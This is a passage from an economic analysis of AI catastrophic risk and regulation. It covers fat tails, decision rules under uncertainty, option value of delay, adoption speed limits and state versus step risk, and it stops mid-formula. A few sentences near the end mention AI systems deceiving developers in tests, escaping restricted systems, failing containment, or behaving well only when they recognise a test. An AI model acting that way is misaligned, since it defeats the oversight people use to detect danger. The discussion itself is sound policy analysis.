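William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who pioneered the economics of climate change, agreed that the choice of distribution matters, but concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. The tail must be fat enough, and the value of an extra unit of consumption must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. He developed the argument in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

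That second requirement is hard to defend. In the example above, the product starts growing again where consumption is 0.7 percent of today's, or about $270 a year for someone who now spends $40,000. At thirty standard deviations, the product is about 180 times as large as at the central forecast, and that person lives on about one cent a year. The infinity therefore comes entirely from futures in which nobody could be alive. Nordhaus makes the same point with an asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. The formula implies paying even if the odds of a collision were one in a number with a million zeros, whereas societies accept tiny chances of disaster when prevention is ruinously expensive.

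He also looked for a fat enough tail in economic history, using output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output fell by more than half within a decade in 1.1 percent of his 6,543 overlapping observations. The chance of a collapse shrank roughly with the fourth power of the output that remained, so a collapse that left half as much output was about 16 times less likely. He judged from this that the theorem would apply only to people more risk averse than economists normally observe.

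This evidence is weaker than he suggests. His test for when the average becomes infinite appears to be off by one. If the chance of collapse shrinks with the third power, the average is already infinite at γ = 3, but he says γ must reach 4. For the very worst collapses he estimated a power of only about 2.3, which would put the threshold well within the range of 2 to 5 that economists commonly use for γ. Those estimates rest on very few cases, including Liberia, and no country in the data came close to zero output. The stronger objection is still that consumption cannot approach zero while people are alive.

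Nordhaus also noticed that the theorem leaves out policy. If nobody could deflect the asteroid, an infinite expected loss would give no reason to do anything about it. For AI, the relevant quantity is how much a given law or research programme reduces the probability of extreme losses, which the theorem does not measure.

In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010), the MIT economist Robert Pindyck compared two forecasts of global warming, each with about a 10 percent chance of warming above 4.5°C. The chance of more than 10°C is 0.7 percent in the thin-tailed forecast and 4 percent in the fat-tailed one. In his model, consumption falls by 83 percent at 5°C and by 94 percent at 15°C. With no limit on the value of an extra unit of consumption, its average is 13 under the thin-tailed forecast and infinite under the fat-tailed one. If Pindyck stops the value from rising beyond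 its level at 5°C, the averages are 10.4 and 7.9 respectively, so the thin-tailed forecast justifies spending more. If he sets the limit at 15°C instead, the averages are 13 and 17, so the fat-tailed forecast justifies spending more.

The thin-tailed forecast can justify more spending on precautions than the fat-tailed one because it gives a higher probability to warming of 2 or 3 degrees, which is also harmful. Pindyck concludes that a fat tail isn't needed to justify insurance against catastrophe. A significant probability of a very large loss is enough, if precautions would reduce the risk at a reasonable cost.

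### Putting a price on civilisation

Weitzman had already put a limit on the loss. His utility function has a floor, a level of consumption so low that it is equivalent to death, and he works out where the floor lies from the value of a life. At γ = 2 the formula is:

floor = 1 / (1 + V)

V is the value of whatever would be lost, measured in multiples of consumption. Weitzman takes 100 as a rough figure for one human life, which puts the floor at about 1 percent of today's consumption. He thinks V should be much higher for the loss of civilisation, or of life on Earth, and uses 1,000 as an illustration. With a floor in place, the most that people would pay to remove a probability q of catastrophe is the share qV / (1 + qV) of their consumption. For a probability of 0.5 percent, this gives:

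| V | What the value might represent | Share of consumption worth giving up |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | A year of life, in Jones's calibration | 3% |
| 100 | A human life | 33% |
| 1,000 | Civilisation, in Weitzman's illustration | 83% |
| 10,000 | Civilisation, valued ten times higher | 98% |

A value of 100 compares a whole life with one year's spending, so the 33 percent is best read as a third of a single year's consumption. The payment is finite in every row, but it depends almost entirely on a number that nobody knows to within a factor of ten. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman argues that economists can remove the infinity by cutting off the tail or limiting utility, but the answer then depends on where they set the cutoff or limit. He wants them to say so openly when they advise governments. He also wants more research on the worst cases and on ways to reduce their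 probability quickly, in place of ever finer estimates of the most likely outcome.

Jones's results on AI don't depend on the dismal theorem, as the Australian Treasury lecture also notes. Jones assumes a single probability of extinction and puts a finite value on a life, and his best budget falls to zero when the risk is small enough. Finding Weitzman's infinity absurd is therefore not a reason to reject Jones's results. Weitzman's warning about sensitivity still applies to them, though, since halving the assumed value of a life in Jones's baseline nearly halved the best budget.

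### Choosing without any probability

A decision-maker who follows the maximin rule chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which requires no probabilities. The table below uses Jones's utility function at γ = 2, in which life today is worth 6, life with ten times today's consumption is worth 6.9, and extinction is worth 0.

| Policy | If advanced AI would be controllable | If it would kill everyone | Expected value at a 1% risk | Expected value at a 20% risk | Worst case |
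|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build it | 6.9 | 0 | 6.83 | 5.52 | 0 |
| Hold back | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Expected value favours building the AI if the risk is below 13 percent. Maximin favours holding back whatever the risk, even one in a billion, and would still do so if controllable AI were worth a thousand times more than in the table.

Few people would use maximin for everything, since it would forbid crossing a road to collect a prize. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, gives three conditions for using it. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the safe option offers, and find some possible outcomes of the other options unacceptable. Sunstein likewise thinks regulators can reasonably use maximin under Knightian uncertainty when one option could end in catastrophe, subject to his warning about high costs and new risks.

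Whether AI meets these conditions depends on what the gains are. In Jones's model, people give up little by forgoing extra wealth but a great deal by forgoing longer lives. If someone is dying of a disease that only faster research could cure in time, they will die under "hold back" whichever state is true. Their worst case is the same under both policies, so maximin gives them no reason to prefer caution.

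A less extreme approach allows for a range of probabilities. In an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961, people can bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls or an urn with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most prefer the urn with known proportions whichever colour they bet on. No single estimate of the chance of drawing red from the other urn can explain that preference, because if the chance of red is below one half, the chance of black must be above it. Economists call this dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion.

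In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler turned it into a decision rule that judges each policy by its lowest expected value across all the probabilities that seem reasonable. Suppose the risk from AI lies somewhere between 1 and 20 percent. At 20 percent, building is worth 5.52, which is less than the 6 from holding back, so the rule favours holding back. Someone who used the midpoint, 10.5 percent, would build. If the range ran only from 1 to 10 percent, the lowest value of building would be 6.21, and the rule would favour building too. The argument about AI is therefore partly about which estimates to take seriously, because a high estimate from one credible person can decide the outcome.

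Weitzman suggests that ambiguity aversion may be unnecessary as a separate principle. When the possible loss has no clear limit, ordinary expected utility already heavily penalizes not knowing the odds. But the loss in the table above is limited, since extinction is worth 0, so expected utility and ambiguity aversion give different advice there.

Rules of this kind still need a list of possible states of the world, and adding one state can change the result. If the list included a natural pandemic that only advanced AI could stop, holding back would also have a worst case of 0, and maximin could no longer choose between the policies.

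Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to lengthen and improve the list, based on an exercise the US government already runs for terrorism insurance. In 2024 the government asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb scattered radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the wind direction specified, although nothing like it had ever happened. For AI, one team would write similarly detailed scenarios, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate their likelihood and cost. Both groups would repeat the work as they learned more.

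In the mathematical version of the proposal, harms move over time from the unimagined to the imagined, so the estimates become more complete than any based on past events alone. The method can also calm fears, because a frightening story told in detail may turn out to need several unlikely steps. Carpenter and colleagues accept that it cannot remove all the ambiguity. The underwriters would still be guessing, and psychologists have found that people often judge a detailed story more likely than a vaguer one that includes it, which is a good reason to keep the writers and the underwriters separate, as the proposal does.

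### Precaution in both directions

The precautionary principle is a more familiar rule for acting without firm probabilities, and its versions vary widely in strength. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Few people object to this version, and it supports much of what advocates of AI regulation ask for. Stronger versions forbid an activity until its promoters have shown that it is safe.

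Sunstein mainly objects that the strong version forbids both action and inaction. The principle forbids releasing a medical AI because the developer cannot prove it will never harm anyone, but it also forbids keeping the AI off the market because a regulator cannot prove that patients will come to no harm without it. He thinks people find the principle's guidance clear only because they overlook some of the risks.

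The usual reply is to reserve the principle for catastrophes. Sunstein accepts a version of this, in which regulators give special weight to catastrophic harms while still counting the cost of preventing them. This restriction removes much of the paralysis, because most technologies have no plausible way of killing millions of people. Some paralysis remains for AI, since both building it and holding back may have a catastrophic worst case. Weitzman called his theorem a very strong form of a "generalized precautionary principle". He asked whether it would freeze all progress if people took it too literally, and admitted he did not have a full answer.

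He did suggest distinguishing catastrophes by how much people already know that limits the danger. Astronomers know the orbits of many asteroids and how often large ones have hit the Earth. He put the chance of a climate cataclysm in the next two centuries at about 10,000 times the chance of a really large impact. Genetically modified crops also worried him less than climate change, because countless mutations have already occurred in nature and few of them produced plants that could take over the wild.

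By this test, AI looks more like climate change than like asteroids. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to count, as there is for asteroid collisions, and nothing comparable to millions of years of natural selection has tested how superintelligent systems behave. Weitzman, however, felt in 2009 that none of the other dangers on his list was nearly as critical as climate change, though he said this might be little more than intuition.

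### Can a tiny probability justify anything?

Critics of the asymmetric-risk argument suspect that it works in the same way as Pascal's mugging, a problem that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later turned into a short dialogue. Suppose a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a thousand times its contents. You refuse, because you think the chance that he is telling the truth is far below one in a thousand. He then raises the offer so high that the promised sum, multiplied by even your tiny estimate of his honesty, exceeds what is in the wallet. If you care only about expected value, you should hand it over. In the critics' comparison, extinction takes the place of the stranger's promise.

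One reply is that utility has limits. With the utility function in the table above, the best outcome imaginable is worth 7 and life today is worth 6. A one-in-a-million chance of unlimited wealth is then worth a millionth of a year's consumption, or 4 cents to someone who spends $40,000 a year. Removing a one-in-a-million chance of losing that year of life is worth 24 cents. At those odds, the stranger's claim justifies paying only cents. But this reply works only if the number of people is fixed, because counting enough descendants can again make the loss arbitrarily large.

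Another option is to ignore probabilities below some floor. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon proposed treating anything less likely than 1 in 10,000 as impossible. But whether a risk falls below the floor depends on how people divide it up. Suppose a regulator ignores any chance of catastrophe below 1 in 100,000, and companies release 1,000 models, each with a chance of 1 in 200,000. Every release passes, yet the total risk is about 0.5 percent. Weitzman objects that such floors are arbitrary, and that in a fat-tailed problem they remove the part of the distribution that matters most. Applying the floor to the combined risk of a whole policy would avoid the problem of division, but somebody would still have to decide where to set it.

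The most useful reply, at least for policy, is to compare each remote possibility with the others. The stranger might do something terrible to people who hand over their wallets, and you have no more reason to expect the reward than the punishment. Similarly, a rule that slows AI down might prevent extinction or make it more likely, which is also a problem for break-even analysis. Such speculations cancel out when there is no evidence on either side, but not when the evidence favours one, and most of the practical dispute over AI is about whether it does.

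The mugging comparison fits some arguments about AI much better than others. Jones assumes a 1 percent risk, roughly the average American's lifetime chance of dying in a car accident, and people spend a good deal to lower that. The comparison fits better when someone asks for money because a particular project might reduce the risk by one part in many millions, and nobody can say whether the true figure is ten times smaller or whether the project does harm. Knowing the size of the danger doesn't settle how much a given project reduces it, and tiny, unsupported numbers usually enter the argument when people estimate that reduction.

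### Several catastrophes at once

AI is only one of the dangers that a cautious government might pay to avoid. Pindyck imagines twelve possible catastrophes, each worth 10 percent of GDP to prevent if it were the only one. Spending that much on each would take 120 percent of GDP, so a government cannot decide how much to spend on each one separately.

Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, consider two disasters, each certain to halve consumption at a future date unless society prevents it. Preventing either one means giving up 35 percent of consumption, both now and at that date. With relative risk aversion of γ = 2, society would give up as much as 40 percent to prevent one disaster while the other still threatens, so each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own. Yet welfare is −5 if society prevents neither, −4.62 if it prevents one and −4.73 if it prevents both.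 The best choice is to prevent only one, because the first sacrifice leaves society poorer and so makes the second hurt more.

They then derive a general rule. Each project's cost and benefit first have to be converted from shares of consumption into percentage changes in utility. The benefits of several projects then add up, while their costs multiply. If society is already going to prevent one catastrophe with benefit B₁, a second project is worth adding only if:

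B₂ / K₂ > 1 + B₁

Here B₂ is the second project's benefit and K₂ is its cost, both measured in utility. Suppose that γ is 3, that preventing the first catastrophe is worth 60 percent of consumption, and that preventing the second is worth 20 percent and would cost 10 percent. B₁ is then 5.25, so B₂ has to be more than 6.25 times K₂. It is 2.4 times K₂, so society should not undertake the second project, even though it looks worthwhile on its own.

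Dealing with the worst threat first and then moving down the list can also go wrong. In one of their examples, if society could prevent only one of three catastrophes, it should prevent the first, and preventing all three would be better still. But the best policy is to prevent the second and third and accept the first. Many small dangers can cause the same difficulty as a few large ones. If preventing each one is worth 2 percent of consumption and costs 1.5 percent, society should prevent 17 of them at γ = 2 and only 6 at γ = 4, however many more there are.

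These results are about disasters that make people poorer. When γ is above 1, other dangers of this kind make preventing any one of them more valuable, because people who may be poor anyway have more need of whatever they can save. With extinction, other dangers make preventing any one of them less valuable. If other causes carry a 20 percent chance of ending humanity, removing a separate 5 percent risk from AI raises the chance of survival by only 4 percentage points, because in the remaining cases something else would have killed everyone.

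How much this matters for AI depends on the amount of money involved. If preventing an AI catastrophe is worth 1 percent of consumption, the hurdle for the next project at γ = 2 rises from 1 to 1.01, and a government can safely judge its AI spending and its pandemic spending separately. If it is worth 50 percent, the hurdle doubles. Judging them separately is fine at the current scale of spending on AI safety, but a government planning to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year on it, as in Jones's baseline, would have to decide at the same time how to handle pandemics, nuclear war and the climate.

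## Does the chance to learn about harms justify slower adoption?

A government may be able to judge a risk better in five years than it can today. If the harm would be permanent, that is a reason to delay adoption, even for people who would accept the gamble if they had to decide now. The strength of this reason depends on how people would learn about the harm, and economists who have modelled AI adoption disagree about that.

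### What waiting is worth

Suppose a new technology brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, with a 10 percent chance that using it also causes a permanent loss of 150. Anyone who waits until the second period learns whether the technology is harmful before using it.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 10 + 10 − 0.1 × 150 | 5 |
| Wait, find out, and adopt only if it is safe | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
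| Wait, learn nothing, and adopt anyway | 10 − 0.1 × 150 | −5 |
| Never adopt | | 0 |

Adopting now is better than never adopting, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would approve the technology, and waiting is better still. But if people learned nothing by waiting, they would face the same danger a period later with only half the benefit left, and they would reject the technology. Adopting now would then be the best choice, worth 5 compared with 0 for waiting.

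The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines option value as the amount that the chance to wait and learn adds to the value of the best choice available without it. Here that is 9 minus 5, or 4. If the loss were below 110, adopting now would beat waiting, so there would be no option value. If it were between 110 and 200, the technology would still pass the ordinary test, though people would do better to delay it.

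In this example, waiting is better than adopting now only if tests during the waiting period catch more than about 71 percent of harmful technologies. If they caught only half, waiting would be worth 2, which is less than adopting now. The loss also has to be permanent. If people could withdraw a harmful technology after the first period, having lost only 20, adopting now would be worth 17 and there would be no reason to wait.

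The idea comes from environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher concluded that when an activity may do irreversible damage, an efficient policy will generally restrict it to some extent. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. In a standard example, the owner of wild land can preserve it now and still develop it later, but cannot restore the wilderness after developing it. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997), Fisher stressed that the value of keeping this option open does not depend on risk aversion and is never negative. In this example, even an owner who cares only about average outcomes should wait.

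Two later findings weaken the idea. The original result covers all-or-nothing choices. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that when people can choose how much to adopt, the case for holding back usually survives but fails if they strongly dislike consumption that varies over time. In Jones's utility function, a high risk aversion coefficient implies that dislike, so more risk aversion does not necessarily strengthen the case for waiting. The OECD also describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, in which option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than valuing the forests properly. Option value probably also matters less for AI than estimating the possible loss well, since those estimates differ by factors of thousands.

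### Spreading a new technology gradually

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to a technology like AI that can spread through the whole economy. In their model, each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster but may be harmful. If it is harmful, a disaster happens at a random date, after which the technology does damage in every sector that uses it. Some of those sectors can switch back to the old technology, and others can't. The longer no disaster happens, the more confident people become that none will.

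A sector should switch to the new technology once:

extra output now > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is harmful, λ is the yearly chance that the disaster strikes if it is, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, these start at 20, 5 and 50 percent, which multiply to a 0.5 percent chance each year of getting stuck with a harmful technology. The 20 percent is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because the model also covers lesser harms.

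The illustration also assumes that damage in a sector, if it comes, is between one and five times the sector's output, that the old technology improves by 2 percent a year, and that the discount rate is 4 percent. Their formula then gives these adoption paths, for a new technology that improves by 2.6 or 3.8 percent a year:

| Years without a disaster | Probability that the technology is harmful | Sectors that should have switched, 2.6% growth | Sectors that should have switched, 3.8% growth |
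|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The sectors with the least possible damage adopt first. Adoption then usually speeds up because the damage worth risking is roughly inversely proportional to the probability of harm. When that probability falls from 10 to 5 percent, the tolerable damage roughly doubles, and it doubles again at 2.5 percent, so more sectors adopt with each halving than with the one before. But if sectors differed in how much they gained from the technology, and not in how much damage it could do, learning would tend to make adoption slow down over time.

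The faster-growing technology should start spreading earlier, after about 9 years instead of 18, but it should take about 59 years to reach every sector instead of 43. Full adoption takes longer for two reasons. First, damage grows with the technology's abilities. For example, an AI that writes better also writes better disinformation. Second, a short delay matters less when growth is fast, because most of the benefits lie far in the future. At a discount rate of 4 percent, an income that grows by 2.6 percent a year is worth about 71 times its current yearly value, and one that grows by 3.8 percent is worth 500 times. Losing a year of the second income therefore gives up only a small share of its value, but lasting damage that grows at the same rate would be a very large loss.

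The size of this effect depends heavily on the choice of 3.8 percent, which is almost as high as the discount rate. The model breaks down if growth exceeds the discount rate, because future benefits then become infinite. It therefore cannot represent the growth of 10 or 30 percent a year that Jones, and Growiec and Prettner, consider. The result also reverses when the possible damage is smaller than the sector's output. The technology is then worth using in the long run even if it is harmful, and faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner. But if the size of the damage is uncertain, even a small chance of large damage calls for a longer wait.

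The planner in this model is risk neutral, so the caution does not come from the ceiling on utility that drives Jones's results. The disaster is also much milder than Jones's, because sectors that can switch back do so and the economy continues.

### Why firms switch too early

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a firm keeps everything it produces but bears only part of the damage it causes. In their illustration, a firm that would cause damage worth four times its output expects to bear only half of it. The firm otherwise follows the same decision rule as the planner. With growth of 2.6 percent, firms in 92 percent of sectors would have switched to the new technology after 30 years, while the planner would have switched only 29 percent.

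Firms may also adopt AI in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. Suppose a platform would cause damage worth five times its output and bear a fifth of it, while a hospital would cause damage worth three times its output and bear all of it. The hospital should adopt AI first, but the platform will because it has less to lose.

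A single tax or rule for all sectors would delay both, but the platform would still adopt first, whatever the tax. Uniform regulation works perfectly only if the sectors that cause the most damage also bear the most damage themselves. Otherwise the rules have to differ between sectors, and regulators need to know roughly where the damage would be worst. One option is a regulatory sandbox, in which low-damage sectors choose freely and the others must wait until a set date to use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some sandbox always improves on no regulation in their model. They see a similar approach in the European Union's AI Act, which has stricter rules for uses such as policing and critical infrastructure.

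American laws on frontier AI mostly regulate models rather than their uses. California's applies to a model based on the computing power used to develop it, regardless of what customers do with it. This makes sense if the danger is that the model escapes its developer's control, which could happen before any sector adopts it. But it does little about harms that depend on use, which are the harms in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

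### If people learn only by using it

In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, nobody uses the new technology for the first 9 or 18 years, yet society keeps learning whether it is harmful. They defend this assumption by arguing that people can recognise many potential misuses without widespread adoption. Joshua Gans calls this learning without use "lab learning" and thinks it explains why they recommend delay. His *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) assumes instead that harms come to light only in use, and that wider use reveals them sooner.

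His model has two periods. If the technology is harmful, people who adopt it at half scale have a 50 percent chance of finding out before the second period, and people who adopt it at full scale are certain to find out. How much they should adopt in the first period also depends on whether they can abandon the technology once they find out. Suppose the benefit is 10 per period, a harmful technology also does damage of 30 per period, and there is no discounting. Someone who can learn nothing should adopt if the probability of harm is below one in three. The table shows how much of the technology people should adopt in the first period when the probability is just below or just above one in three.

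| How people learn | 30% chance of harm | 36% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| They cannot learn | All of it | None |
| By using it, and they can abandon it | All of it | All of it |
| By using it, and they cannot abandon it | 58% | 44% |
| In the lab, and they can abandon it | All of it | None |
| In the lab, and they cannot abandon it | None, if tests would catch more than 1 in 6 harmful technologies | None |

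If people can learn by using the technology and then abandon it, they should adopt fully even when the odds are against them, because one bad period is the price of finding out. In this example, that holds up to a 50 percent chance of harm. If they cannot abandon it, an optimist should be more careful than they would be without any chance to learn, while a mild pessimist should try the technology on a smaller scale instead of refusing it. Above a probability of about 38 percent, they should refuse it altogether. (Gans's manuscript puts these two cutoffs higher, but one formula has a sign error, and the other leaves out a check that adopting is better than never adopting.)

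The more realistic kind of learning depends on the harm. Gans thinks lab tests work well for things that behave the same way in the lab and in the world, such as drugs, building materials and other physical products. They work badly when the harm depends on how people react. A new social media algorithm, for example, may look harmless in a short trial and still change behaviour once everybody uses it. Similarly, Acemoglu and Lensman argue that schools may be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it becomes clear that chatbots harm learning. Some harms of this kind will become apparent only through use, which may also make them permanent.

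Most technologies fall somewhere between reversible and irreversible. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, notes that governments eventually replaced leaded petrol and the gases that damaged the ozone layer, although the substitutes cost more at the time. Other choices were much harder to reverse. Early nuclear submarines used light-water reactors, and companies that built civilian power stations followed, so designs that may have been safer fell too far behind to compete. Scientists have known for decades that petrol cars pollute more than electric ones, but drivers have only recently begun to switch in large numbers. One way to make AI easier to reverse is to keep alternative designs in development, and Gans recommends funding research on types of AI that the market neglects.

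### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

A regulator usually has to deal with both kinds of learning, and with a company that knows more than the regulator does. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model these problems together in *Technology Speed Limits*. An AI company decides at each date how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back. It learns as it scales up and as time passes. It may care less about harms than the public does, or stand to gain more from success. The regulator does not know exactly what the company has learned or what it wants.

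Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend a cap on scale that changes over time. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose today if it controlled the technology, given everything it knows, and updates the cap when new evidence arrives. For example, it might allow a system a million users this year and ten million next year, as long as no alarming evidence appears in between. The company may always stay below the cap.

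This rule guarantees that the public does at least as well on average as if the regulator had run the technology itself, whatever the company knows and however little it cares about harm. No policy can guarantee more, because the company may know nothing that the regulator doesn't. The guarantee holds because the company always wants to expand at least as much as the public would. If it stops short of the cap, it must have seen something discouraging or be worried that it soon will, and the public would have even more reason to stop. The regulator therefore never has to make a reluctant company speed up, or to find out why it is reluctant.

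Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, this is the only policy among those with this guarantee that the regulator would never later want to change. For instance, a rule that also penalised companies for scaling up below the cap would discourage expansion that the regulator wants, so the regulator would be tempted to drop the penalty. Such stability matters because governments find it hard to bind their successors.

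The guarantee depends on the quality of the regulator's information. A regulator that badly underestimates the danger will set the cap too high, and the company may go all the way up to it. The model has only one company, so it doesn't account for rivals abroad who ignore the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how anyone would enforce them. Among the federal proposals, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to their idea, since it would let CAISI limit how fast a company's AI improves.

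They do not think a moving cap necessarily means slowing down now. In June 2026, they wrote that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 looked premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had caused no significant harm and had taught people a great deal. LawAI (2026) reports that by late August several AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute had disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents. Under an adaptive cap, such evidence could justify a lower limit than the regulator had planned.

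### Which harms can people learn from?

When a harm is frequent, visible and reversible, like faulty chatbot advice and many kinds of online fraud, people usually learn about it fastest by using AI. For these harms, a long delay would postpone both the benefits and the discovery of what goes wrong, so Gans's model is a better guide than Acemoglu and Lensman's. The case for delay is stronger where harm builds up slowly and is hard to undo, as may happen in schools.

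Human extinction fits neither model well. In Gans's, people see the harm and then decide whether to continue, which they can't do if the first disaster kills everyone. In Acemoglu and Lensman's, each year without a disaster lowers the probability that the technology is dangerous, but the size of the drop depends on how soon a dangerous technology would cause one. If the chance of a disaster were 5 percent each year, 20 quiet years would lower a 20 percent probability of danger to about 8 percent. If the yearly chance were 0.5 percent, they would lower it only to about 18 percent. And if the danger begins only once AI can overpower people, they learn almost nothing about it from the quiet years before that point.

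If people cannot learn about a danger in advance, the option value of waiting is zero. Unless they use the time to make the technology safer, they can only take the gamble or refuse it, as in Jones's second model. Koh and Sanguanmoo can add safety research to their model, but allowing time for that research is a different argument for delay from learning whether there is a danger.

In practice, an AI that deceives its developers in a test, or escapes a restricted computer system and does limited damage, may give some warning of what a more capable one would do. Slower scaling is then valuable because it gives people time to notice the warning before the next step. For catastrophic risks, a moving cap makes most sense in this situation. This reasoning depends on small failures coming before large ones and resembling them, and nobody has established either. A system that behaved well only when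 it recognised a test would give no warning in the lab.

Small trials do not solve this problem by themselves. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, recommends paying a limited cost to try a technology before committing to it. It also notes, from earlier research, that a staged decision preserves a real option only if the possible loss is bounded and there is a meaningful decision to make later. A trial of a customer-service chatbot meets both conditions, but a trial of a system capable of escaping might meet neither, since a single copy could cause the disaster however few people were using it.

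Winter and Bullock apply option value to the government's own abilities. They would avoid heavy restrictions for now and spend public money on the capacity to impose them later, through reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, government testing and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. They expect the burden on AI companies to be negligible. This is a sensible way to prepare for dangers that give some warning, and a regulator would need much the same information to set an adaptive cap. They go too far in concluding that virtually anything governments can do to improve the odds even slightly will justify its cost. That reasoning would justify opposite policies equally well, as break-even analysis does when applied to extinction.

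## Could delay make things worse?

During a delay, patients die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure, the world stays exposed to other catastrophes, and a less careful rival may catch up. *The right way to regulate AI* (2024), an economist's commentary in the Oman Observer, makes the simplest objection, that a pause "would only delay such benefits" as better cancer detection.

Whether delay increases the total risk depends on how the risk builds up. Nuclear arsenals bring some chance of war every year, so the total risk grows for as long as they exist. Training an AI far more capable than any before it may bring a one-off risk that is the same this year as in ten years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the first kind "state risk", because it comes from remaining in a situation, and the second "step risk", because it comes from moving to a new one. Many economists call the second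 kind "transition risk". Delay increases state risk, and it lowers step risk only if people use the time to make the step safer or never take it.

### Getting through a dangerous period faster

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with a model that contains only state risk. The yearly chance of catastrophe depends on how advanced the world's technology is and on nothing else. Suppose humanity has to pass through a stretch of development that brings an extinction risk of 1 percent a year, and is safe afterwards. If that takes 50 years at the normal pace, speed makes a large difference:

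| Pace of technology | Years in the dangerous period | Chance of surviving it |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 25 | 78% |
| Normal | 50 | 61% |
| Half as fast | 100 | 37% |
| Stopped for good | No end | 0% |

Faster technological progress can raise next year's risk by bringing a dangerous technology sooner, but still lower the total risk over time. If the danger never faded, catastrophe would come eventually at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore argue that anyone who hopes for a long future must hope the present is a temporary "time of perils", an idea they trace to the astronomer Carl Sagan. They imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The yearly risk may have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

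Their reason to expect the danger to fade is that richer societies can afford more safety. In their second model the yearly risk is proportional to:

A^α × x^β, with β greater than α

Here A is the level of technology, which is also the most people could consume, and x is the share they consume after giving up the rest for safety. If α = 1 and β = 2, and technology doubles while consumption stays the same, x halves and the risk is 2 × ¼, or half what it was. People become more willing to make this sacrifice as they get richer, for the same reason that Jones's planner accepts less risk. The risk can then rise at first and fall later, a pattern economists have also described for pollution and call a Kuznets curve.

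All this concerns technology as a whole, whereas people who want to slow AI usually want other technology to keep advancing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that supporting vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may well do more for safety than changing the overall pace. They also give an example in which safety improves over time, however fast technology advances. The yearly risk is the level of technology divided by the square of the time elapsed. If technology grows with the square root of time, humanity may survive forever, but if it grows with time to the power of 1.5, eventual catastrophe is certain. AI safety is partly like this, since researchers need time to run tests and find flaws.

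Step risk further weakens the case for speed. If each new experiment carries a fixed risk, doing the same experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged, but if haste makes experiments riskier, the total rises. Suppose the yearly risk rises with the square of the pace. Doubling the pace then quadruples the yearly risk and halves the time needed for the same experiments, so the total risk doubles.

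The newer version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. 2PM's business blog, *Strategy* (2026), quotes the paper's finding that this rate can be finite when step risk rises steeply with speed, but stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. 2PM takes this to mean that slowing down does not reduce long-term risk, which goes too far. A positive best rate rules out stopping for ever, but AI may still be advancing faster than that rate, in which case slowing down would reduce risk.

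A short pause also adds little risk if the present is fairly safe. With a state risk of 0.1 percent a year, a one-year pause adds about 0.1 percentage points to the total risk. If the step to superintelligence carried a 10 percent risk of extinction, the pause would lower the total risk as long as it removed more than a hundredth of that 10 percent.

### The people who would die waiting

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, discusses a different harm that delay could cause. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette. His models include only people who are already alive.

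Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would give them 1,400, which is how long they would live if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Under these assumptions, launching it now raises average lifespan as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

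People can also wait while safety research lowers the risk. They should stop waiting when the risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

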